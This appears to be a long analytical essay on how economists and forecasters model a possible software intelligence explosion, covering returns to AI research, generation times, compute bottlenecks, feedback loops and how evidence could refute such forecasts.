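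The power form also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes, which Ho and Whitfill find implausible because experiments take time and some discoveries must come before others. They report an alternative by Philip Trammell in which the current level of the software limits how much extra effort can achieve, but it is harder to estimate. In the power form, diminishing returns alone can slow progress but never stop it. Eth and Davidson get around this by assuming that r falls, reaching zero at the physical limits of what a fixed stock of hardware can do.

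### Generation time

A differential equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. But AI improves in steps, because each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares it to the delay in the feedback howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People rarely notice such short steps, but a generation of AI can take months or years.

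If generation times are constant, or shrink but never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so $A$ is finite on that date, however large the gains are. For example, if each generation adds $A^2$, $A$ grows very fast but never reaches infinity, whereas under $dA/dt = A^2$ it reaches infinity in finite time.

$A$ can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Generations of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, fit into one year. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. By Ord's theorem, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and $A$ grows without bound over successive generations.

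Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that generation $n$ takes $1/n$ of a year and multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. Then $A$ grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Now suppose that generation $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ of a year and adds only $1/n$ to $A$. Each gain is smaller than the last, but $A$ still reaches infinity at a finite, though distant, date.

Moravec had found the same boundary in his own version of Solomonoff's model, in papers from 1999 and 2003. He noticed that computing speed does not have to double in each generation for the total time to be finite. If the machines of generation $n$ are $n^2$ times as fast as those of the first, and design times shrink to match, the generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 times the length of the first. If the machines are only $n$ times as fast, the sum is infinite.

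The effect is large even for forecasts that stop well short of infinity. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but they note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose AI improved only once every three months, when a new generation arrived, with the same λ, β and initial pace. After 18 months, $A$ would be 18 times its starting value, compared with about 1,900 times under the smooth equation. Progress would take 27 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17.

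Assuming a fixed three months is too strict, because companies can improve a model after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the training itself. Eth and Davidson argue that such gains could make training runs progressively faster. Chan and colleagues think it unclear how much faster training can get, and Ord expects training time to have a minimum. The loops Ord lists take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for the main training of a model, and seconds for rewriting the software around it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

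If generations have a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, growth would begin at the exponential rate of human research, speed up as AI shortened the time between generations, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off as improvements ran out. This could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

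### What A measures

The step $R = kA$ is exact only if $A$ means the efficiency of running AI systems. If running them takes half the computing power, the same hardware can run twice as many. But existing estimates of r for AI research use the efficiency of training, and more efficient training lets a company build a more capable system, not run more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues keep the equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

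Good's argument was about machines that design smarter machines, whereas an equation in which $A$ is efficiency describes machines that design more efficient ones. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for the result. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mixture. But more copies are a poor substitute for better ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

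Eth and Davidson avoid the problem through their definition of a software doubling. A gain in capability counts as one doubling if it increases AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This definition makes research effort proportional to $A$, but it shifts the difficulty to measuring $A$. They concede that the unit is less clear before AI can do all the research, and every historical record comes from that period.

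*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reports a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in $A$ might yield a thousand times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Numbers and speed together account for a factor of 4,000. The remaining factor of 250 has to represent the gain in capability, and nobody has a tested way to convert capability gains into multiples of $A$.

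People who agree on which of two systems is more intelligent can still disagree about what numbers to assign them. In chess, for example, the premise of the fizzle, that exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, fits programs rated on the usual Elo scale. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of Elo points, it also multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The same programs therefore show logarithmic returns when measured by Elo rating and a power law when measured by strength.

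Switching between a measure and its logarithm can also change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity at a finite date, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. Switching between other measures can turn an infinite value into a finite one. For example, when a system stops making mistakes, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100%. Ord applies this to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it works.

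Definitions can also settle the question by accident. Yudkowsky discusses a definition under which a program improves itself only by increasing its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. In an isolated, deterministic system, this complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. He replies that the proof is relevant to an intelligence explosion only if a machine needs that kind of complexity to invent powerful technology, and he thinks it plainly does not.

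He usually defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently across many fields, but he doubted that this definition was suitable here and preferred quantities closer to what people have observed. Algorithmic efficiency is one such quantity, because researchers can measure how much computing power a fixed level of performance takes. Ho and Whitfill think that replacing it with intelligence could raise or lower r. Smarter researchers might be worth far more than extra ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute (the amount of hardware combined with the efficiency of the software), which would lower r.

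## Modelling the mechanisms that produce the returns

The research equation reduces the whole process of finding improvements to two numbers, λ and β. Economists estimate them from periods when people did the research, and forecasters then apply them to a time when AI does it. That works only if the numbers depend on the problems being studied and not on who does the research.

λ probably fails this test. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, and people do so partly because they share what they know slowly, through speech and writing. AI copies might pass on what they learn directly and duplicate less. Or, being identical, they might all have the same idea on the same morning. In either case the human value would be wrong for AI, and a modeller would have to go a level deeper and describe what causes the duplication.

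Yudkowsky looks for underlying quantities that stay stable while minds improve in speed, size and software. He suggests describing how chess programs improve with computing power and engineering hours instead of by calendar year. That description would still hold if the number of engineers changed, but not if the engineers became cleverer, so he would add their ability as another input. A modeller can stop adding inputs once the remaining parameters are expected to keep their values when AI replaces human researchers.

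### Where ideas come from

β may pass the test, because economists can derive it from how good ideas are distributed. The economist Samuel Kortum published such a model in 1997. In a simple version, each research attempt is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and only the best technique so far counts. Suppose the chance that a draw beats level $x$ is $x^{-\theta}$. The best of $D$ draws is then roughly $D^{1/\theta}$. If researchers make $R$ draws a year, the best technique $A$ improves at

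$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{1}{\theta}\,R\,A^{1-\theta}$$

This is the research equation with λ equal to 1 and β equal to θ. If θ is 2, techniques twice as good are four times as rare, so the returns to research, $r$, are 1/2 and fully automated research slows down. If θ is 0.5, techniques twice as good are only 1.4 times as rare, so $r$ is 2 and fully automated research speeds up. The same θ applies to an AI that draws from the same pool.

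After $D$ draws in the model, the next one has a one in $D$ chance of setting a record, so the number of records per year stays constant if research effort grows exponentially. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents had hardly grown while the number of researchers rose.

The value of β depends on how rare the best ideas are. If each extra point of quality makes an idea ten times as rare, the best of $D$ draws has a quality of about $\log_{10} D$, the same logarithm as in the fizzle. β then rises with $A$ instead of staying fixed. Charles Jones showed in a 2023 paper on recipes that combining ideas can offset this. With $n$ ingredients there are $2^n$ possible recipes, and the best has a quality of about $\log_{10} 2^n$, or $0.3n$, so every new ingredient adds the same amount. If research consists of finding ingredients, β is 1, and $r$ is exactly 1 when nobody duplicates work.

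But 50 ingredients make about $10^{15}$ recipes, and someone has to find the good ones. Martin Weitzman addressed a similar problem in a 1998 model in which new ideas come from pairs of old ones, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. If each researcher's output rose in proportion to the number of pairs, β would be −1 and a fixed group of people could cause an explosion without any AI. Weitzman argued that people run out of capacity to develop ideas long before they run out of combinations. If each researcher can develop only a fixed number of ideas a year, the number of new ideas depends on research effort alone, and β is 1 when $A$ counts ideas.

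The historical record is evidence against a β below zero. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The same record is less useful for choosing among positive values of β, because it gives only the ratio of λ to β.

None of these models address whether a better mind would search better. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that this depends on whether the quality of designs follows a pattern. If every design's quality is an independent random draw, intelligence does not help, and progress depends on how many designs people can test. If similar designs have similar quality, or the good ones follow some other pattern, an AI could skip most of the tests. Laboratory records should distinguish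 the two cases, because in a purely random search an expert's experiments would succeed no more often than a novice's. It is hard to believe that search is purely random in any real field, but ruling that out would not show how much of the pattern human experts have missed.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples in an orchard. Once the robot has picked every apple within reach, more hours or more robots of the same height add very little. A taller robot, which represents a better model, can reach the next layer. For AI agents of one generation, β is therefore low at first and then rises steeply, a pattern that a single value estimated from human research would miss. They estimate that the steep rise comes at about a month of professional effort, based on a loose reading of the evidence as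 of March 2026.

If this mechanism is right, agents should gain a lot on code that only people have tuned, gain little on code that the same agents have already worked over, and gain again when a new model arrives. Optimising compilers, an older kind of software that makes other programs run faster, show something similar. Yudkowsky observes that running one on itself repeatedly does not start an explosion.

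### Scarce inputs

Research on AI needs computing power for experiments as well as thought. Whitfill and Wu split research effort into these two inputs. Leaving out a constant, and in the notation used so far, their equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}F^{\lambda}, \qquad F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is computing power for experiments, $L$ is labour and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Now suppose an AI arrives that can do everything a human researcher does, while the stock of hardware stays the same. Labour becomes the human researchers plus a number of AI researchers proportional to $A$. As $A$ grows, the humans stop mattering and $L$ grows in step with $A$. What happens next depends on σ.

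If σ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. $F$ then approaches a fixed multiple of $K$, and extra researchers add almost nothing. The growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{-\beta}$, which rises only if β is below zero. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

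If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The growth rate is proportional to $A^{(1-\gamma)\lambda-\beta}$, so it rises if

$$r > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With equal weights on the two inputs, $r$ has to exceed 2. Chan and colleagues used a value of 1.39, which would be enough only if the weight on computing power were below 0.28.

If σ is above 1, the labour term outgrows the other, $F$ becomes proportional to $A$, and the condition is again that $r$ exceeds 1.

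These conditions describe the long run, and a σ below 1 still allows a temporary acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, calculates how fast software progress could get with unlimited AI labour, fixed hardware and equal weights.

| σ | Highest possible speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
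| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1.00 | no limit |

A study of American manufacturing found a σ of 0.7, which would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Forethought considers any cap below ten implausible, since unlimited researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. A washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such improvements. Forethought also objects that the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two in factory studies, but would change by many powers of ten in an intelligence explosion. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

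Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and the note describes the choice within that range as unimportant early on. This seems to understate how much the choice matters. With ten times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.8 times at σ = 0.83 and 3.2 times at σ = 1. With a thousand times the labour, the speed-ups are 10 and 32 times, and with a hundred thousand times the labour, they are 20 and 316 times.

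The definition of the scarce input matters as much as σ. If research needs experiments of a fixed size, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When $A$ doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments and twice as many researchers. Both inputs grow with $A$, so $F$ does too, and the condition is $r$ above 1 whatever the value of σ. But perhaps research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of these, because the largest runs become more capable at the same rate. In that case, the experiment input does not grow while hardware is fixed.

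Forethought looks at the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that a shortage of such experiments was not already holding progress back. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the number of researchers also grew and may have made up for the shortage.

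σ itself should have left a trace in company budgets. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will buy $10^{\sigma}$ times as much of it per researcher. With a σ of 0.5 that is about 3 times as much, and the share of spending on computing power falls. With a σ of 1.5 it is about 32 times as much, and the share rises. Whitfill and Wu applied this test to AI companies and got opposite answers for total computing power and for near-frontier experiments.

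### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues use a graph to track the different routes by which AI can speed up its own progress. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and is labelled with an elasticity. In their baseline model, algorithmic efficiency affects further improvements directly, usually by making them harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find improvements. They call this second route the core feedback loop.

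Each arrow in a loop multiplies the percentage change passed along it, so the loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of improvement is also 0.4, the total is 0.8. The rate of improvement then rises more slowly than efficiency, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 13% with every doubling of efficiency. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that a 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by 1.4%, the core loop's strength becomes 0.7 and the total 1.1. The percentage growth rate then rises by about 7% with every doubling, with no increase in staff or hardware.

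Cunningham and colleagues call a total above 1 self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the narrower case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The research equation with full automation is a special case. Its direct effect is $1-\beta$ and its core loop is λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

Multiplying the elasticities along the loop also removes one difficulty of measuring intelligence, because the choice of capability scale does not affect the product as long as both elasticities use the same scale. For example, squaring every capability score doubles the elasticity from efficiency to capabilities from 0.5 to 1 and halves the elasticity from capabilities to improvements from 0.8 to 0.4, so the product is still 0.4.

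The direct effect should be visible in any industry's history, by measuring how much research a given percentage gain takes as the technology matures. But most of the history of AI contains no evidence of the core loop, because AI systems contributed nothing to AI research and the arrow from capabilities to improvements therefore had a strength of zero. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by assuming that human labour, AI labour and experiments add up to one index of research effort, which has the same effect on progress whatever it consists of. This lets them apply human data to AI, but the assumption fails if, for example, human researchers duplicate work and AI researchers do not.

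Other loops run through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power or data, which makes better AI. Such a loop could sustain an acceleration even if nobody improved an algorithm. If it is operating, better capabilities should raise a company's revenue, and higher revenue should increase its purchases of hardware. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors have paid for most of their spending. The record therefore mixes the effect of capabilities with the effect of investors' expectations.

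### Partial automation and ceilings

So far, AI has taken over only some research tasks. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the extreme case, a project's tasks must all be done one after another. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, the project goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI at its share of the work can't speed it up further.

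The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that must run two processes, so the computation it needs is the sum of what each one uses. Suppose each process uses half the total and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of its original level, so the system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises that figure to 1.98, and it can never reach 2. Progress speeds up and then stalls, which they call a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because the algorithm reaches its maximum efficiency. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double.

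They expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. If so, the record of algorithmic progress should be uneven, with some components improving quickly and then levelling off while others limit the overall pace. Chip design is an older example of partial automation. By 2013 a large processor had over two billion transistors and nobody could design one without software, but transistor density had stayed on its old trend. Automating part of the work may have only offset the growing difficulty of the rest.

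A ceiling can also come from hardware, because many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$ and $T$ is the computing power for training. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 takes capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising $A$ to 1,000 adds nothing unless $T$ also grows. One estimate for the main training of language models finds faster algorithmic progress at the largest scale, 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. Another possible explanation is that developers knew they would soon have more computing power, so they looked for algorithms that would use it. If hardware stopped growing, they might look for different ones, and the ceiling would then be a result of their choices.

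AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which determine what AI can do for the economy. Because only narrow capabilities feed back, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capabilities lag. Whether they lag depends on how the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If the feedback loops add up to 1.1, broad capabilities also accelerate as long as each 1% rise in efficiency reduces that elasticity by less than 0.1%.

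Chess is a historical example of the gap, since the first programs to beat the best human players could do nothing else. But because those programs couldn't write software, chess is weak evidence about whether skill at AI research would spill over into other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues mention that it could, for example, if a narrow system discovered how to learn from very few examples while improving its test scores, since that would help with almost everything.

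### More minds or better minds

An AI with extra computing power could run more copies of itself, run faster, run a larger model or look for a better design. The research equation treats all of these as more research effort. Yudkowsky thinks their returns differ, and ranks them as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality".

Yudkowsky argues that speed beats quantity, citing the joke that nine women can't make a baby in one month. He also notes that a fast processor can imitate many slow ones working in parallel, while the reverse is not always possible. Size beats quantity for a similar reason. If an engineer splits one processor into ten parts that can exchange little information, the parts do no better than the whole on any problem and much worse on many. Yudkowsky guesses that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would be no improvement, though he admits to "considerable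 handwaving". He argues that quality also beats quantity, because no number of chimpanzees can match one person's intellectual work.

Hanson's growth model represented only an increase in the number of minds, which he defended as a necessary simplification. Yudkowsky agreed that models have to leave things out, but said that Hanson's omissions all biased its growth forecast downwards.

That depends on whether the other investments meet limits of their own. Thinking faster does little for a researcher who is waiting for results. Astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so if they thought twice as fast, they would still mostly have to wait for observations. Yudkowsky raises this case himself, and answers that most laboratories close at night, which they would not do if equipment were the bottleneck. But AI research depends on large experiments, so it may be more like astronomy than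 like the work of those laboratories.

The ranking also cannot hold at every level of investment. If better designs return more than extra copies, a sensible AI will put its computing power into designs until their returns fall to about the same level as those from copies. Yudkowsky uses this principle when he writes about evolution. His ranking is best read as a claim about where the first large gains are, starting from a world that has only been able to add more people.

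There is some evidence on quality. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was a factor of six. Cunningham and colleagues use an older study of the trade-off between computing power for training a model and computing power for running it. The study implies that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, is worth as much as running 16 to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. By that rule, 11 to 120 copies of the older model could replace one copy of the newer model in research. This is difficult to believe for hard problems, which suggests that the rule fails over large gaps, as Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example would predict.

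If adding people has low returns, history should contain fields that grew a lot but sped up very little. Yudkowsky thinks science as a whole is an example, because he sees no more real change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite far more scientists. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of over fifty thousand people who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky concedes that this example is substantially weakened because Kasparov could read the team's discussions, while they could not read his thoughts.

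The record of science has at least three explanations that lead to different forecasts. Perhaps problems got harder as fast as scientists joined, in which case AI will face the same difficulty. Perhaps each discovery has to wait for the one before, in which case AI would help by thinking faster but not by running more copies. Or perhaps committees, funding rules and old professors who resist new ideas hold science back, and AI could escape all of them. Yudkowsky leans towards the third explanation, though he notes that the sociology of science is not his field.

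### The cost of depth

Including each mechanism makes a model more likely to remain accurate when AI replaces human researchers, but also adds parameters to estimate. The research equation has λ and β, and a record of steady growth gives only their ratio. Separating labour from computing power adds σ and γ, for which Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies. Adding the economic loops to the model of Cunningham and colleagues requires five more elasticities. Modelling growth spurts and narrow capabilities requires even more data, because the modeller must estimate how an elasticity changes, which takes a longer record than estimating its present value.

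Cunningham and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much a gain in AI capabilities speeds up research, without modelling how capabilities, human researchers and experiments combine. That would replace several uncertain parameters with one number. But they expect the number to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. To forecast how far it will rise, a modeller still has to estimate how these inputs combine, using data from the few years in which AI has done any research.

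## Stating which histories would refute a theory

A model with feedback loops, bottlenecks and ceilings can match almost any past, because each extra parameter gives its author another way to fit unexpected data. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. He distrusted the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory because it could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. A theory that AI progress will speed up unless bottlenecks slow it down has the same weakness, since it fits whatever happens.

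A precise-looking theory can also fail to rule out any history. For example, nobody can observe the returns to research, r, so the claim that r is 1.4 rules out a history only when combined with figures for how fast research effort grew and how accurately people measured the result.

### An invented record

Suppose software research effort tripled every year for four years. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so efficiency should multiply by $3^r$ each year. An r of 0.5 predicts 1.7-fold growth a year, an r of 1 predicts 3-fold growth, and an r of 1.4 predicts 4.7-fold growth. A rival theory is that efficiency follows the logarithm of cumulative effort, in which case it rises by the same amount each year, as in 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and its percentage growth keeps falling.

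Efficiency grew 3-fold in each of the four years, from 1 to 81. This growth figure has a standard error of a factor of 1.2, mostly from the choice of benchmark, which affects all four years alike. Two standard errors either way give a range from 2.1-fold to 4.3-fold. An r of 1 implies exactly the observed growth, while r values of 0.5 and 1.4 imply growth outside this range.

Testing the logarithmic theory takes more care, because it leaves the size of the yearly addition open. If people had measured efficiency only at the start and the end, the theory would fit perfectly, with four yearly additions of 20 taking efficiency from 1 to 81. The yearly readings refute it. Whatever the size of the addition, the fourth one cannot raise efficiency by more than a third, since efficiency already includes three equal additions. Efficiency actually tripled that year, which is more than four standard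 errors above that limit.

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler warn psychologists against relying on evidence like that perfect fit to two points. They say a good fit doesn't show how many outcomes the theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, or whether any of them was likely in the first place.

The size of the error matters as much as the prediction. With a standard error of a factor of 1.5, neither 0.5 nor 1.4 would have been refuted. Better measurement makes the test harder to pass for a theory that predicts a number, but easier for one that predicts only a direction. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), credits the psychologist Meehl with making this observation in 1967. "More research brings more progress" predicts only a direction, so almost any sufficiently accurate record of a working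 field would confirm it.

### Weighing what survives

Fitting a single best curve to this record gives r = 1, which forecasts steady exponential growth after automation. Yudkowsky's procedure of averaging over every curve that the record doesn't rule out gives the same result if the cut-off is two standard errors, because only one of the four theories remains. But this cut-off treats r = 1.4, which misses by 2.4 standard errors, the same as a theory that misses by ten.

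The Bayesian version replaces the cut-off with weights. Each theory starts with a prior weight, here 25%. The modeller multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the theory makes the observed result, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the likelihood is proportional to

$$e^{-z^2/2}, \qquad z = \frac{\ln(\text{predicted growth}/\text{observed growth})}{\ln 1.2}$$

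where $z$ is the distance in standard errors. This gives 1 for r = 1, about 0.055 for r = 1.4 and 0.011 for r = 0.5, with practically nothing for the logarithmic curve. The weight on r = 1 rises to 94%. The chance that fully automated research accelerates, which among these theories requires r = 1.4, falls from 25% to 5%.

That 94% is not credible, because it depends on a prior that puts a quarter of its weight on r being exactly 1 and none on 0.9 or 1.1. If the prior instead makes every value of r from 0 to 2 equally likely, the same record gives a 95% range of 0.67 to 1.33, and the forecast changes from "almost certainly steady" to a 50% chance of acceleration.

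The range of values a theory allows also affects how much credit a narrow prediction earns. Suppose one theorist says r is exactly 1 and another allows anything from 0 to 2. Both can match 3-fold growth, but the flexible theory spreads its probability over everything from no growth to 9-fold growth. It therefore makes the observed result less probable, and the record favours the exact theory almost five to one. Had efficiency grown 4.7-fold, the record would have favoured the flexible theory almost four to one. The exact theory deserves some reward for taking this risk, but the size of the reward depends heavily on the range its rival allows. If the flexible theorist allows values up to 20, the estimate of r does not change, but the odds against the flexible theory become ten times worse. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, object to computing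 the probabilities of rival models partly for this reason. They prefer to build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases, as the continuous range of r does here.

Connecting the record of human research to the forecast about AI requires a coherence assumption, a statement about how the curves in a model constrain one another. Here the assumption is that r keeps its value when AI takes over the research. If a modeller drops it and lets r take any value after automation, regardless of the earlier one, every possible history gives the same forecast. In the four-theory version, the chance of acceleration would stay at 25% whatever the field's record looked like. Someone who thinks r might shift by up to 0.3 can still learn from the past, though not from a record that points to an r of exactly 1.

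### When the effort figure is uncertain

All of this took the tripling of effort as given. Now suppose that effort doubled each year if one counts researchers, but grew 5-fold if one counts mainly computing power for experiments, and nobody knows the right mixture. With efficiency still growing 3-fold, the implied r runs from

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2} \approx 1.58 \quad \text{down to} \quad \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5} \approx 0.68$$

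An r of 1.4 now fits perfectly if effort grew 2.2-fold. An r of 0.5 is no longer ruled out either, because with 5-fold growth in effort it predicts 2.2-fold growth in efficiency, which is within two standard errors of the measured growth. In the table, every growth rate of effort between those limits is equally likely.

| Theory | Before the record | Effort tripled | Effort grew 2- to 5-fold | Forecast after automation |
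|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25% | 1% | 7% | slows down |
| r = 1 | 25% | 94% | 60% | steady exponential |
| r = 1.4 | 25% | 5% | 33% | accelerates |
| Logarithmic | 25% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | slows almost to a halt |

In the version with a continuous range, the chance of acceleration rises only from 50% to 53%, but the forecast becomes much vaguer. The 95% range for r widens to between 0.58 and 1.74. If λ is 1, the pace of progress after ten further doublings of efficiency could be anywhere from 1/150 to 19 times the starting pace, compared with 1/28 to 5.5 times when effort was known to have tripled.

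The logarithmic theory remains refuted. It predicts that efficiency rises by equal amounts each year if effort grows at any steady rate, fast or slow, and the record does not have that shape. Even if effort had doubled each year for three years and then grown 5-fold in the fourth, efficiency could have grown at most 1.8-fold in that fourth year. Predictions about the shape of the record are worth looking for when the inputs are hard to measure.

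The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a physicist can only test hypotheses as a group. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended this to all knowledge, and argued that people can hold on to any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. In the example, the group consists of r = 1.4 and the auxiliary assumptions that effort tripled, growth was steady, the benchmark kept its meaning, and researchers and computing power add up to a single index. Rejecting any one of these assumptions could save the theory.

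Sometimes the auxiliary assumption really is to blame. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept his theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

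### Which patches to allow

Someone who defends r = 1.4 against the original result by saying that effort grew only 2.2-fold is keeping the theory and changing an assumption used to test it. Astronomers did the same when they kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain Uranus's orbit. Whether this defence is legitimate depends on what else the claim about effort implies.

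Popper accepted that a theory can always be rescued in this way, but thought that the rescue lowers its scientific status. He objected to rescues that rely on claims nobody can test independently. The claim about effort can be tested independently, since payrolls and computing bills could refute it. Nobody could test a claim that the benchmark missed exactly the improvements the theory needed and that no other benchmark could detect them either.

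Imre Lakatos thought Popper's rules too strict for real science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his alternative, which judges a series of theories, called a research programme, instead of a single theory. The theories share a hard core, here r = 1.4, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Supporters may keep the core and adjust the belt as often as they like, provided that each new version predicts something unexpected and some of those predictions come true. If their adjustments only explain known results, the programme is degenerating. Under this rule, the defender of r = 1.4 must make a new prediction, perhaps that efficiency will grow 4.7-fold in another field where audited effort triples.

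Lakatos's rule is closer to how scientists behave, but reaching a verdict with it can take a very long time. Copernicus's system implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published. People who want a forecast of an intelligence explosion cannot wait that long. It is better to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. Gelman and Shalizi mention this possibility as the most obvious weakness in Quine's and Duhem's argument. An audit that put the growth of effort between 2.9-fold and 3.1-fold would again rule out both 0.5 and 1.4.

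### Evidence the author already knew

Everyone who writes a theory of an intelligence explosion already knows about Moore's Law and the growth of the world economy. Known facts like these can refute a theory as thoroughly as new ones can, but it is hard to judge how much credit a theory deserves for agreeing with them.

Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that early discussions of what counts as a prediction commonly focused on whether the fact was known before the theory. Later writers have focused more on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. Astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory, but on the later view the orbit still counts as a prediction of the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

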